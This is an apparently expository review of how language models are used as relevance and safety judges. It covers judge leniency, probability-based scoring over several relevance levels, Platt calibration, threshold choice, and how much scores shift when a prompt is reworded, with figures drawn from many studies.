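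Llama's cut-off of 0.5 is a convention that nobody tuned on gold labels. A higher cut-off would have rejected more relevant and non-relevant articles alike. As a rough estimate from the toy model's normal curves, a cut-off high enough to accept only 22% of the highly ranked non-relevant articles would accept about 51% of the relevant ones, against 61% for GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the difference between the two judges could come from the cut-off, but GPT-4.1-mini also seems somewhat better at telling relevant articles from non-relevant ones. Its cut-off can't be adjusted this way because the researchers had only its written answers.

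Saha and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more conservative. That is a lot to conclude from three models. They also rank GPT-4o-mini as the most advanced of the three, although it is older than GPT-4.1-mini.

The strict results may also involve a mismatch of definitions, in the opposite direction. INEX counts a long article as relevant if even one sentence is highlighted, but a model asked to classify the whole article could reasonably label it irrelevant if nearly all of it is about something else.

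A second task gives some support to this idea. The researchers asked the models to extract the relevant text from articles already known to be relevant. Depending on the examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini replied that there was no relevant information in 19, 173 or 340 of the 4,858 articles from 2009. That is at most 7%, compared with the 39% of the same articles it had rejected in the yes/no task. The extraction prompt implies that the article contains relevant text, which encourages the model to extract something even when it would otherwise say no. The extracts also only partly matched the assessors' highlights. With one set of examples, the assessors had highlighted 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini extracted.

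Llama was lenient in this task too. It marked more than half of the article as relevant in 81% of the 2009 cases when given the examples that worked best for it.

Saha and colleagues conclude that false positives are not strongly associated with query words, contrary to Alaofi and colleagues' finding. For the highly ranked non-relevant articles, they compared Llama's probability of relevance with BM25, a standard score for how well a document's words match a query. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the 2009 collection and 0.28 for 2010.

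The two results can be reconciled. All the articles in this group had ranked in the top 100, so most of them probably matched the query's words fairly well, and restricting a sample in this way tends to weaken a correlation. Alaofi and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly by changing the words in a passage and observing what happened to its grade. Inserting the query can easily make a model call an irrelevant passage relevant, even if BM25 explains little of the variation among ordinary Wikipedia articles.

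### Leniency in graded and newer judges

Among the models that Alaofi and colleagues tested with graded labels, Command-R+ was even more lenient than Claude 3 Opus. It gave a 2 or a 3 to between 70% and 84% of the passages, depending on the prompt, while the assessors gave those grades to a third. The open model LLaMA3 70B gave them to between 59% and 67%.

*NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of Brazilian legal documents that allows a cleaner check, because several people judged each document. Four auditors from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts graded 812 query–document pairs as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. Every auditor who gave a grade chose "irrelevant" for 360 of the pairs. If a model disagrees with all of them, an odd gold label is a less likely explanation.

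With a simple prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 also labeled 77% of these pairs irrelevant, compared with 62% for sabiazinho-4, a model built for Brazilian Portuguese, and 51% for GPT-5 mini. The remaining pairs got one of the two higher grades, so these errors include documents labeled only partially relevant. The definition of that grade is broad, covering any document that mentions the query's topic.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked the models to give a short reason before the grade. This changed the average size of the errors by no more than 0.02 grades, and they conclude that it had little effect. But sabiazinho-4 accepted irrelevant documents more often, with its agreement on the unanimously irrelevant pairs falling from 62% to 48%. It called fewer documents irrelevant and fewer fully relevant, so its labels moved towards the middle of the scale.

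*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a similar effect of wording outside search. Ten recent models marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied, and were 96.5% accurate on average. With a minimal prompt, 81% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct. A long prompt with detailed rules and examples lowered that share to 52%, although accuracy hardly changed.

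The choice of model mattered even more. On 124 items where the judges almost all agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by marking correct answers wrong, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by marking wrong answers correct. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient partly because it favors related models. These percentages are also based on few mistakes, because a judge with average accuracy makes only about 21 errors in 600 answers. Marking an answer against a known solution is a more clearly defined task than judging relevance, but some judges were still lenient and others strict when they had only two options.

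## Scoring with probabilities over several relevance levels

A yes/no prompt has no good answer for a partly relevant document. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that this makes a model's answers noisy or biased, so in 2023 they added intermediate relevance levels to the prompt and scored each document using the probabilities of all the levels. This improved ranking. Later studies tested whether the scores stay the same when the wording changes and whether they can be read as probabilities.

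### From several labels to one score

The three-level prompt asks the model to judge whether a query and a document are "Highly Relevant", "Somewhat Relevant" or "Not Relevant". The evaluator doesn't let the model write an answer, but measures the log-likelihood of each label as the next piece of text. For a label of several tokens, this is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The next step extends the two-answer formula to any number of levels:

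p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

expected relevance = Σ_k p_k × y_k

Here s_k is the log-likelihood of level k, and y_k is that level's value (0 for "Not", 1 for "Somewhat" and 2 for "Highly Relevant").

Suppose a model gives three passages the following probabilities, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other text each time.

| Invented example | Not | Somewhat | Highly | Written label | Expected relevance |
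|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Somewhat | 1.13 |
| Passage B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Somewhat | 1.31 |
| Passage C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Not | 0.94 |

Dividing passage A's probabilities by 0.80 gives 0.125, 0.625 and 0.25, so its expected relevance is 0.625 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.125. Passages A and B have the same written label, but B has a higher expected relevance. Passage C gets the written label "Not Relevant", although the model gives the two relevant levels a higher combined probability (0.50) than "Not" (0.30).

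A simpler variant ranks by the likelihood of the highest relevance label alone, so it scores one label per document instead of three. In the example, the order becomes B, C, A. Passage C moves above A because the variant does not use the probability of "Not Relevant".

### Results on eight collections

Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on eight collections from BEIR, a benchmark that covers topics including COVID-19 research, scientific claims and news. BM25, the word-matching method, retrieved 100 documents for each query, and Google's FLAN PaLM2 S then reordered them.

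They measured the result with NDCG@10, which is higher when highly graded documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The metric divides the grade of the document at rank r by log₂(r + 1), so a grade counts in full at rank 1, 63% at rank 2, 50% at rank 3 and 29% at rank 10. It adds up these discounted grades and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. If a query has only one relevant document, placing it first gives a score of 1 and placing it third gives 0.5.

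| What the model chooses from | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25's order, no language model | 0.434 |
| "Yes", "No" | 0.477 |
| "Relevant", "Not Relevant" | 0.479 |
| Three levels in words | 0.499 |
| Four levels in words | 0.497 |
| A scale from 0 to 2 | 0.477 |
| A scale from 0 to 4 | 0.502 |
| A scale from 0 to 10 | 0.475 |

Replacing the words in the three-level prompt with digits from 0 to 2 lowered this model's score as much as going back to yes/no answers. The open model FLAN-UL2 scored nearly the same with both, 0.487 with digits and 0.485 with words.

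Ranking by the label the model wrote was much worse than ranking by expected relevance. With three levels it scored 0.399, below the BM25 order that the model was reranking. Ties are the main reason, since with three labels at least 34 of 100 documents must share one. Ranking by the top label's likelihood alone scored 0.501, about the same as expected relevance.

Zhuang and colleagues also varied the value of "Somewhat Relevant" while keeping the other two labels at 0 and 2. Setting it to 0 left NDCG@10 at 0.500. Setting it to 2, which treats "Somewhat" and "Highly" as equal, lowered NDCG@10 to 0.478, almost the same as the two-label result. The middle level seems to help by keeping partly relevant documents out of the top category. With two labels, many of the better documents scored close to 1.

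Defining the labels gave part of the benefit of adding a third level. When the prompt included TREC's definitions, the two-label score rose from 0.479 to 0.491 and the three-level score from 0.499 to 0.503, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.020 to 0.012.

These results show that ranking improved, but not that the labels were better or that the scores changed less with wording. In their closest test of wording, Zhuang and colleagues replaced one label at a time. Changing "Not Relevant" to "Irrelevant" lowered the two-label score from 0.479 to 0.472, and changing "Somewhat" to "Partially" lowered the three-level score from 0.499 to 0.498. They suggest that three levels may be more robust. But the first change renamed one of only two labels, while the second renamed the middle label, whose value hardly affects the ranking unless it is close to the top label's value. One replacement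 in each format is also too few to show whether three levels are more robust.

### Rankings from likelihoods also change with the wording

*An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 768 prompts that score one document at a time. The prompts combine four ways of asking the question, four answer formats, six choices of tone (including none), an optional role and four arrangements of the prompt's parts. Five open models reordered BM25's top 100 results with every prompt. The table shows NDCG@10 on TREC's 2019 passages for four prompts from earlier papers and for the best of the 768.

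| Model | Yes/no | True/false | Three levels | Scale 0–4 | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.618 | 0.648 | 0.647 | 0.516 | 0.692 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.616 | 0.669 | 0.630 | 0.605 | 0.701 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.629 | 0.656 | 0.645 | 0.407 | 0.686 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.585 | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.558 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.418 | 0.481 | 0.376 | 0.389 | 0.533 |

The true/false prompt scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the yes/no prompt with every model, although both offer two answers. The true/false prompt asks whether the passage is relevant instead of whether it answers the query, and it puts the passage before the query. The three-level prompt beat the yes/no prompt with four of the five models, but it beat the true/false prompt only with Mistral-7B. The wording of a two-answer prompt can therefore matter more than adding a third level.

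Some prompts made the ranking worse than no reranking at all. *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) reports a score of 0.506 for BM25's own order on the same 43 queries. Flan-T5-XXL fell well below that with the scale from 0 to 4, and Llama 3 8B did so with all four of the earlier prompts. The scale's poor results may come from how its answers were scored. Sun and colleagues describe ranking by the likelihood of "yes" but don't explain how they scored answers in other formats.

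A constant shift in the log-odds would leave NDCG@10 unchanged, so these wordings must have moved some documents' scores more than others.

Sun and colleagues also tested prompts that compare two documents, pick the best of a small set or sort a whole list. Results varied most between prompts that score one document at a time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the single-document prompts covered four questions and four answer formats, while the pairwise prompts used one question and one answer format and differed only in tone, role and arrangement. The scores in the "best prompt" column are also optimistic, because Sun and colleagues chose each best prompt using the same queries they report results on.

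No wording was best everywhere. Among the best single-document prompts, 86% put the passage before the query and 80% gave the model a role, but tone words showed no clear pattern. Small formatting changes, such as quotation marks and line breaks, made no significant difference.

A similar dependence appears in question answering. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) measured the token probability of the same answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that produced the answer. The models also stated their confidence in words. Switching between the two measurements changed the gap between token probability and stated confidence by about as much as the gap itself. The main tests used five open models and four datasets, and the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

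### Decision models and a reproduction

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev, the first of a type called decision models. A user gives Jev a question, a list of possible answers and the material to judge, and Jev returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. A language model's usual training does not require its probabilities to be calibrated, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains. TypeSafe says it trained Jev to give calibrated probabilities, but according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), the company has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward.

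*Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2023 experiment with FLAN-UL2 and then gave the same task to Jev. (Shengyao Zhuang led this study, and Honglei Zhuang led the 2023 one.) With FLAN-UL2, three relevance labels again scored higher than two, at 0.474 compared with 0.436. Every average was 0.005 to 0.024 lower than in the original. On the scientific claims, the two-label prompt scored 0.482, compared with 0.563 in the original. Longer excerpts from the documents didn't close the gap, so the remaining explanation is unreported details such as formatting, preprocessing or the exact version of the model.

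In the reproduction, the scores for written labels also depend heavily on how ties are broken. On the COVID-19 collection, FLAN-UL2 wrote the lowest label for 4,793 of 5,000 documents. When tied documents stayed in BM25's order, the written three-level label scored 0.440 on average, not far below the 0.474 from expected relevance. With ties in random order, written labels scored between 0.20 and 0.36, depending on the prompt. This model's labels would be extremely strict, even though the probabilities behind them rank documents fairly well.

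Adding relevance levels barely changed the decision models' scores. Jev scored 0.528 with two levels and 0.520 with three, and two open decision models gained about 0.006.

In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, Fernandes and Pereira (2026) found a similar pattern on NormasTCU, a collection of Brazilian legal documents. They used the 2023 prompts with two, three and four levels, in English and in Portuguese, plus a longer prompt that gave Jev the role of a specialist. NDCG@10 ranged from 0.384 to 0.403 across the seven prompts, compared with 0.356 for BM25. That range is small, but the collection has only 46 queries and they ran no significance tests.

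Jev was less reliable when it had to choose a label. In a separate test on the same collection, it gave one of the two higher grades to 231 (45%) of the 513 documents whose reference label was "irrelevant".

### How a two-parameter correction works

To test calibration, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues gave the models TREC's four grade definitions and a reminder that "Related" does not count as relevant. They added the probabilities of grades 2 and 3 and compared the sum with the assessors' labels. Only 66% of the 2021 passages that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant, compared with 64% for FLAN-UL2. A vague criterion probably doesn't explain these overestimates, because the prompt stated the cutoff.

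Jev also gave a score of exactly 0 or 1 to 1,006 of the 2,786 passages, and 158 of those scores were wrong. Log loss is the average of −ln of the probability given to the correct answer. It would be infinite for a probability of 0, so the researchers replaced 0 with one in a million, which gives each of these errors a loss of 13.8. Together, the 158 errors add about 0.78 to Jev's log loss, which is 1.315 in total.

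They corrected the scores with Platt scaling, a standard method with two parameters:

x = ln(p / (1 − p))

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·x + b)))

The first line turns the model's probability p into log-odds. The second multiplies the log-odds by a, adds b and turns the result back into a probability. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Changing b moves all the log-odds up or down by the same amount, like the constant shift in the toy example. Fitting means choosing the a and b that make the human labels most probable.

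With the invented values a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. The corrected log-odds are 0.5 × 2.94 − 0.5 = 0.97, which gives a corrected score of 0.73. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.38, and 0.10 becomes 0.17. The order of the documents stays the same as long as a is positive.

Zhuang, Ma and colleagues fitted a and b on 2,257 labelled pairs from 2019 and applied them unchanged to the 2021 data, which has new queries and a new version of the passage collection. The table shows the results for Jev. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the passage is relevant and 0 if not. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the share of relevant passages, after sorting the scores into ten bins.

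| Jev on the 2021 passages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.213 | 0.147 |
| Log loss | 1.315 | 0.478 |
| Calibration error | 0.211 | 0.100 |
| AUC | 0.861 | 0.861 |

The correction removed about half of the calibration error, and the highest scores were still somewhat too high.

The correction transferred less well to other kinds of collection. On four BEIR collections, Jev's average log loss fell, but its Brier score rose from 0.197 to 0.214. Those collections count grade 1 as relevant, while the correction was fitted to labels that count it as not relevant, which may explain part of the failure.

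Platt scaling can fail more severely when the share of relevant passages differs between the data used to fit it and the data it is applied to. Dinzinger and colleagues fitted it for several ranking models on a dataset with about one labelled relevant passage per query, then applied it to TREC queries, which have many more. The corrected probabilities were far too low. At a threshold of 0.5, one model's F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision with the share of relevant passages found, dropped from 51.0 to 5.7.

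### Choosing where to cut the list

Calibrated probabilities can also replace a tuned threshold. If p_i is the probability that the document at rank i is relevant, the expected F1 from keeping the top k documents is roughly:

F1(k) = 2 × (p_1 + … + p_k) / (k + sum of all p_i)

Suppose five documents have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 2.6. Keeping two gives an F1 of 3.4 / 4.6 = 0.74, keeping three gives 4.4 / 5.6 = 0.79, and keeping four gives 5.0 / 6.6 = 0.76, so keeping three is best. Adding another document raises F1 only if its probability is more than half of the F1 reached so far.

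With this rule and corrected probabilities, Jev reached an F1 of 0.638 on the 2021 data. A threshold tuned on the 2019 labels reached 0.630, and always keeping ten documents reached 0.506. The tuned threshold was 0.30, so 0.5 isn't necessarily the best cutoff between relevant and non-relevant passages, even after calibration.

### One changed question, very different probabilities

Zhuang, Ma and colleagues tested rewording by giving Jev the two-label question from 2023 instead of the question with TREC's definitions. Before correction, the Brier score worsened from 0.213 to 0.322. After they fitted a separate correction for each question, the scores were 0.147 with TREC's definitions and 0.156 with the two-label question. Six more wordings, including a paraphrase and two yes/no questions, gave Brier scores from 0.196 to 0.308 before correction. After correction, none of the six was more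 than 0.006 worse than the question with TREC's definitions.

For Jev, rewording mostly changed the scale of the probabilities and left the order of the passages nearly the same. This supports the constant-shift model much better than Sun and colleagues' results do. But the raw probability scores were not stable, and making them comparable required human labels and a new fit for every wording.

Dinzinger and colleagues found the same pattern in more models. They compared the question "Does document {doc} answer the query?" with one that asked whether the document was relevant, defined as answering the query or containing "information that directly addresses it". Kev is an open imitation of Jev, and the three Qwen models are ordinary language models without extra training. Calibration error is measured on TREC's 2019–2023 passages, and NDCG@10 is averaged over ten collections.

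| Model | Calibration error: "answer" | Calibration error: "relevant" | NDCG@10: "answer" | NDCG@10: "relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.075 | 0.224 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Kev-27B | 0.076 | 0.156 | 0.601 | 0.611 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.231 | 0.383 | 0.511 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.165 | 0.283 | 0.531 | 0.537 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.564 | 0.574 |

Jev's calibration error tripled with the looser question, while its ranking improved slightly. The two questions set different criteria, and the first is closer to TREC's definition of relevance, so the change in wording is partly a change in meaning. A user who didn't know how the assessors had defined relevance could easily have chosen either question.

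Jev's calibration error of 0.075 is also much lower than the 0.211 that Zhuang, Ma and colleagues measured, but the data and the wording differ. Jev also received all 100 passages at once in the runs shown here. When it received one passage at a time, as in *Beyond Ranking*, its error with the "answer" question was 0.125. On another task, choosing the better of two answers, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports an error of 0.019 for a newer version, Jev 1.14, so a model's calibration on one task is a poor guide to its calibration on relevance.

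### Five yes/no criteria on one scale

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, keep the yes/no format but use five questions of rising strictness. Their method, developed at the company Cohere, borrows item response theory from educational testing, which places test-takers and questions on the same scale. Here the documents take the test. The chance that a document passes criterion c is:

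P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_c(θ − β_c)))

θ is the document's relevance, β_c is the criterion's difficulty, and γ_c is how sharply the criterion separates documents above and below that difficulty. When θ equals β_c, the chance of passing is 50%. The table shows the values fitted to the answers of Qwen3.5-397B, with the chance of passing calculated for a document at θ = 0.

| Criterion | Difficulty β | Sharpness γ | Chance of passing at θ = 0 |
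|---|---|---|---|
| Topic clearly related to the query | −2.57 | 1.17 | 95% |
| Contains specific, useful information | −2.00 | 1.05 | 89% |
| Discusses the particular entity or detail | −0.25 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Directly answers the main question | 0.71 | 1.16 | 30% |
| Treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 0.69 | 6% |

"Related to the topic" and "answers the question" are two measured points on one scale. In the 13 small collections used for this fit, 20.7% of the candidate documents are above the first point and 5.1% are above the second.

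Five yes/no answers still leave many documents tied, so the model also scores documents in groups of ten, and the method ranks them using only the score differences within each group. These scores aren't comparable across queries, because the best document for one query may be worse than a mediocre document for another. For each query, the method therefore multiplies the scores by one number and adds another, choosing both to fit the model's answers to the five criteria. This calculation has the same form as Platt scaling but needs no human labels. It can't correct mistakes the model makes consistently on the criteria.

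Schmidt and colleagues checked the results against 7,080 grades from 46 paid annotators. Adjusting the scale raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The final score is a weighted average of the five probabilities of passing. It ranked a useful document above a less useful one 91% of the time, and its calibration error against the annotators' grades was 0.054. The annotators answered questions that resembled the rubric, which probably improved the agreement between their grades and the scores.

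They also reworded the rubric's criteria and the instructions for the group comparisons, using Qwen3.6-27B on TREC's 2019 and 2020 passages. They then checked whether the labels still favoured the same search reranker in each pair. With the original wording, 76 pairs differed clearly. Three paraphrases of the rubric, each combined with five versions of the comparison instructions, reversed none of them. A rewording that makes one criterion easier may do little harm, because each new fit re-estimates the difficulties. The test doesn't show how much individual documents' scores changed.

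Changing how widely the criteria varied in difficulty caused more reversals. Of the 20 reversals in the experiment, 17 came from a rubric whose criteria were all easy, so that good and mediocre documents passed nearly all of them.

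## Fifteen rewordings of one safety question: do probabilities hold still?

Jev's probabilities changed a lot with the question, but some of the new questions also changed what counted as relevant. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) kept the task fixed and measured how much a single item's probability changes when only the prompt does. The models classified images, some with accompanying text, as safe or unsafe, so the results apply to relevance only by analogy. The scoring method is the same, though; *ReGround* (2026), for example, uses the same two-answer formula to judge whether part of a paper helps to address a reviewer's comment.

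### Same labels, different wording

Weng and colleagues tested seven open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on two benchmarks, which makes 14 cases. UnsafeBench has 2,037 test images, and HoliSafe-Bench has 4,031 images paired with a user's query. About 40% of the items in each benchmark are unsafe.

Each of the 15 prompts tells the model to begin its answer with U for unsafe or S for safe. Five prompts forbid any further text, five allow a short explanation, and five allow an explanation in a set format. The score depends only on the first token, so an explanation after it can't affect the score. None of the prompts defines "unsafe", so the model has to supply its own criterion each time. A prompt with detailed definitions, like UMBRELA's, might give steadier scores, but this experiment didn't test this.

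### How far one item moves

Weng and colleagues computed the standard deviation of each item's 15 probabilities. The average over all items ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 across the 14 cases. For example, an item's standard deviation is 0.16 if its probability is 0.95 under 14 wordings and 0.30 under the other, and 0.31 if its probability is 0.95 under 13 wordings and 0.05 under the other two.

The table shows the results on UnsafeBench. The "steadiest" and "least steady" columns cover the tenths of the items with the smallest and largest standard deviations. The last two columns describe each model's median prompt, which ranked eighth of the 15 in the quality of its probabilities.

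| Model | Average standard deviation | Errors, steadiest tenth | Errors, least steady tenth | Median prompt: accuracy | Median prompt: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.26 | 25% | 50% | 66% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.24 | 17% | 46% | 71% | 93% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.16 | 16% | 44% | 71% | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.24 | 19% | 49% | 73% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 | 17% | 48% | 75% | 99% |
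| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 48% | 67% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.28 | 33% | 46% | 50% | 72% |

In all 14 cases, the models more often misclassified the items whose probabilities varied more across wordings. Part of this link is arithmetic, because when the wordings give different answers for an item, some of those answers must be wrong. In the tenth of items where Qwen3-VL-8B's probabilities varied most, an average of 36% of the wordings went against the majority answer, so the error rate could not have been below 36%. The lower error rates for the steadiest items are more informative, because a model could give the same wrong answer under every wording. The models still misclassified 16% to 33% of the steadiest items.

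Confidence here is the probability the model assigned to its most likely answer. For the median prompt, confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points across the 14 cases. Gemma was the most extreme on UnsafeBench, where its confidence was above 0.9 on 94.5% of its errors.

Small changes in wording moved Gemma's scores a lot, even though its confidence was very high. On the UnsafeBench training images, its average confidence was at least 97% with 14 of the 15 wordings, so a standard deviation of about 0.25 means that some scores jumped from near 1 to near 0. When scores are this extreme, a probability is hardly steadier than a yes/no label. A jump from 0.99 to 0.01 changes the log-odds by 9.2.

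### Paraphrases and one broken prompt

Differences among paraphrases within the same output format accounted for 87% of the variance, and differences between the three formats' averages accounted for the other 13%. Whether the prompt allowed an explanation therefore mattered much less than the wording of the request.

Not all the paraphrases worked, though. One prompt begins "Binary safety decision required", defines the two letters and allows a short explanation in parentheses. On the training images, it gave Qwen3-VL-8B an AUC of 0.43 and Gemma 0.37, so both models tended to give higher unsafe scores to safe images than to unsafe ones. The other 14 prompts gave both models AUCs between 0.72 and 0.79. In 13 of the 14 cases, at least one wording had an AUC of 0.515 or less, which is effectively no better than guessing.

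A constant shift in the log-odds can't cause this. The 87% includes these failures, so some of that variance comes from broken prompts rather than ordinary differences between working ones. Weng and colleagues don't report how much would remain without the broken prompts. In the relevance experiments, by contrast, rewording barely changed how Jev ordered the passages.

### Averaging over wordings

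The simplest fix is to run all 15 prompts and average the probabilities. Weng and colleagues judge the result mainly by negative log-likelihood (NLL), called log loss in the tests of Jev. NLL is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better. A correct answer given a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while a wrong answer has a loss of 2.30 if given a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 if given 0.99. Answering 0.5 every time gives an NLL of 0.69.

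Averaging helps because it makes confident mistakes less extreme. Suppose three wordings give an unsafe image probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. Their NLLs are 0.01, 0.01 and 4.61, which average 1.54. The average probability is 0.66, and its NLL is only 0.41. Because the logarithm is concave, the NLL of the averaged probability is never higher than the prompts' average NLL. Averaging isn't guaranteed to beat the best single prompt, but it did in 13 of the 14 cases, even though Weng and colleagues used the test labels to identify that prompt. Calibration error was lower than with the best single prompt in 10 cases.

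A few prompts give most of the gain from using all 15. A typical single prompt had an NLL of 1.54, a typical set of three had 1.02 and the full set had 0.68, so three prompts gave 60% of the improvement. Seven gave 83%. The choice of prompts still matters a great deal, as the middle 80% of three-prompt sets had NLLs from 0.66 to 1.28.

Removing a constant shift did much less. Weng and colleagues subtracted one randomly chosen prompt's average log-odds over the whole benchmark, which requires no labels. This lowered its average NLL from 1.37 to 1.28. A constant can't correct overconfidence because it shifts every score in the same direction, while scores near 0 need to rise and scores near 1 need to fall.

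The averaged scores were still not very good probabilities. On HoliSafe-Bench, a constant prediction of 0.403, the share of unsafe images in UnsafeBench's training set, had a lower NLL than the averaged scores for five of the seven models. On UnsafeBench, the averaged scores had a lower NLL than the constant for six of the seven. The averaged scores are more useful for deciding which items to block, with an AUC of 0.73, because a constant gives every item the same score. But averaging improved the ranking of items less consistently than it improved the probabilities, with a higher AUC than the median prompt in only 9 of 14 cases.

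Relevant documents are usually rarer than the unsafe images in these benchmarks. When Weng and colleagues reweighted the data so that only 5% of items were unsafe, the average still had clearly lower NLL than the prompt with the best training NLL in 12 of 14 cases. Its calibration error was clearly lower in 10 cases and clearly higher in the other four.

### One corrected prompt or a corrected average

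With labelled examples, a single prompt can do better than the uncorrected average. Weng and colleagues paired each of the 15 prompts with no correction or one of three corrections, including the two-parameter correction used for Jev, and used UnsafeBench's 8,109 training images to choose among the 60 combinations. They chose a correction for the 15-prompt average in the same way, then applied both choices unchanged to the test data.

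The false positive rates in the table come from thresholds that Weng and colleagues set on the same training images, aiming to wrongly flag at most 5% of safe items.

| Score | Queries per item | NLL, UnsafeBench | NLL, HoliSafe-Bench | False positives, UnsafeBench | False positives, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected average | 15 | 0.624 | 0.743 | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| One corrected prompt | 1 | 0.546 | 0.680 | 5.1% | 19.5% |
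| Corrected average | 15 | 0.566 | 0.651 | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| Constant of 0.403 | 0 | 0.666 | 0.685 | – | – |

On new images from UnsafeBench, the single corrected prompt had a lower NLL than the corrected average for all seven models. On HoliSafe-Bench, the corrected average had the lower NLL for six of the seven. Gemma accounted for about half of that advantage, and for two of the six models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

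The choice of prompt should also take the correction into account. The broken "Binary safety decision" prompt had the lowest uncorrected NLL of the 15 for both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma. With Qwen, it ranked worse than chance and got 59% of the training images wrong, against 31% for a typical prompt, but its NLL was still the lowest because the model was much less confident in its errors.

### A 5% limit that became 17%

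All three scores had false positive rates near the 5% limit on UnsafeBench and far above it on HoliSafe-Bench. For the uncorrected average, the rate on HoliSafe-Bench ranged from 2.6% to 27.0%, depending on the model. Correcting the average did not change its false positive rates because the correction preserves the order of the items, so a threshold set to allow a 5% false positive rate flags the same items before and after.

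The thresholds also caught more unsafe items on HoliSafe-Bench, 41% compared with 30% for the uncorrected average. Higher overall scores on the second benchmark would produce this pattern. In a relevance collection with 900 non-relevant documents, the same change would raise false positives from 54 to 157.

Meng and colleagues moved a threshold from one year's TREC passages to another's, which is probably an easier test than moving one between the benchmarks here. HoliSafe-Bench adds a query to each image, so the benchmarks differed in both their material and the text of their prompts. A search team would be making a similar change if it moved a threshold from web passages to legal documents.

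Rewording can also raise false positives on the same benchmark. Weng and colleagues cite Safety-Flag, a content moderation study in which paraphrasing the policy changed false-positive rates by up to 48 percentage points. In 11 of 12 model-benchmark combinations, the errors still leaned in the same direction after the paraphrase.

### Does likelihood scoring create the instability?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The usual scoring method for multiple-choice questions compares the likelihoods of the answer options, and it can mark a model wrong when the model would have written the correct answer in another form. As an alternative, Hua and colleagues let the models write freely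 and had Gemini 2.0 Flash check each reply against the known answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 with likelihood scoring to 0.005 with the written answers. The average rank correlation between the templates' orderings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On maths problems, careful rules for recognising equivalent expressions gave nearly the same stability as Gemini, so a language model like Gemini isn't always needed to get stable results.

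These figures describe accuracy over a whole benchmark, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of the written answers. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct with some templates and wrong with others. The share was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The safety experiment measured changes in individual items, so the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to.

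Newer models' accuracy can also be very stable. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), changing the prompt changed the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by less than two percentage points on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. But the strongest models got 97% to 99% right, so there were few borderline questions where a different prompt could change the answer. Smaller models showed no significant differences either, but their results varied too much to rule out a change of two points.

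Marking by a second model is also harder for relevance judgments. Gemini had a correct answer to compare with, while a relevance judge's yes or no is itself the measurement. A second model could help read an untidy reply, but it would need gold labels or a judgment of its own to tell whether the first judgment was right. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) adds that the second model's instructions are another prompt, whose wording may affect the results.

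A related objection is that the first token may not be the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable option letter at the first position with the answer the model then wrote. On opinion questions, the two differed in up to 66% of cases for Llama 2 7B, which often refused to answer or might begin with a word such as "Sure". When Wang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, written answers were more consistent than first-token choices for five of six models. Some of that consistency may come from refusals, since repeated refusals count as consistent answers.

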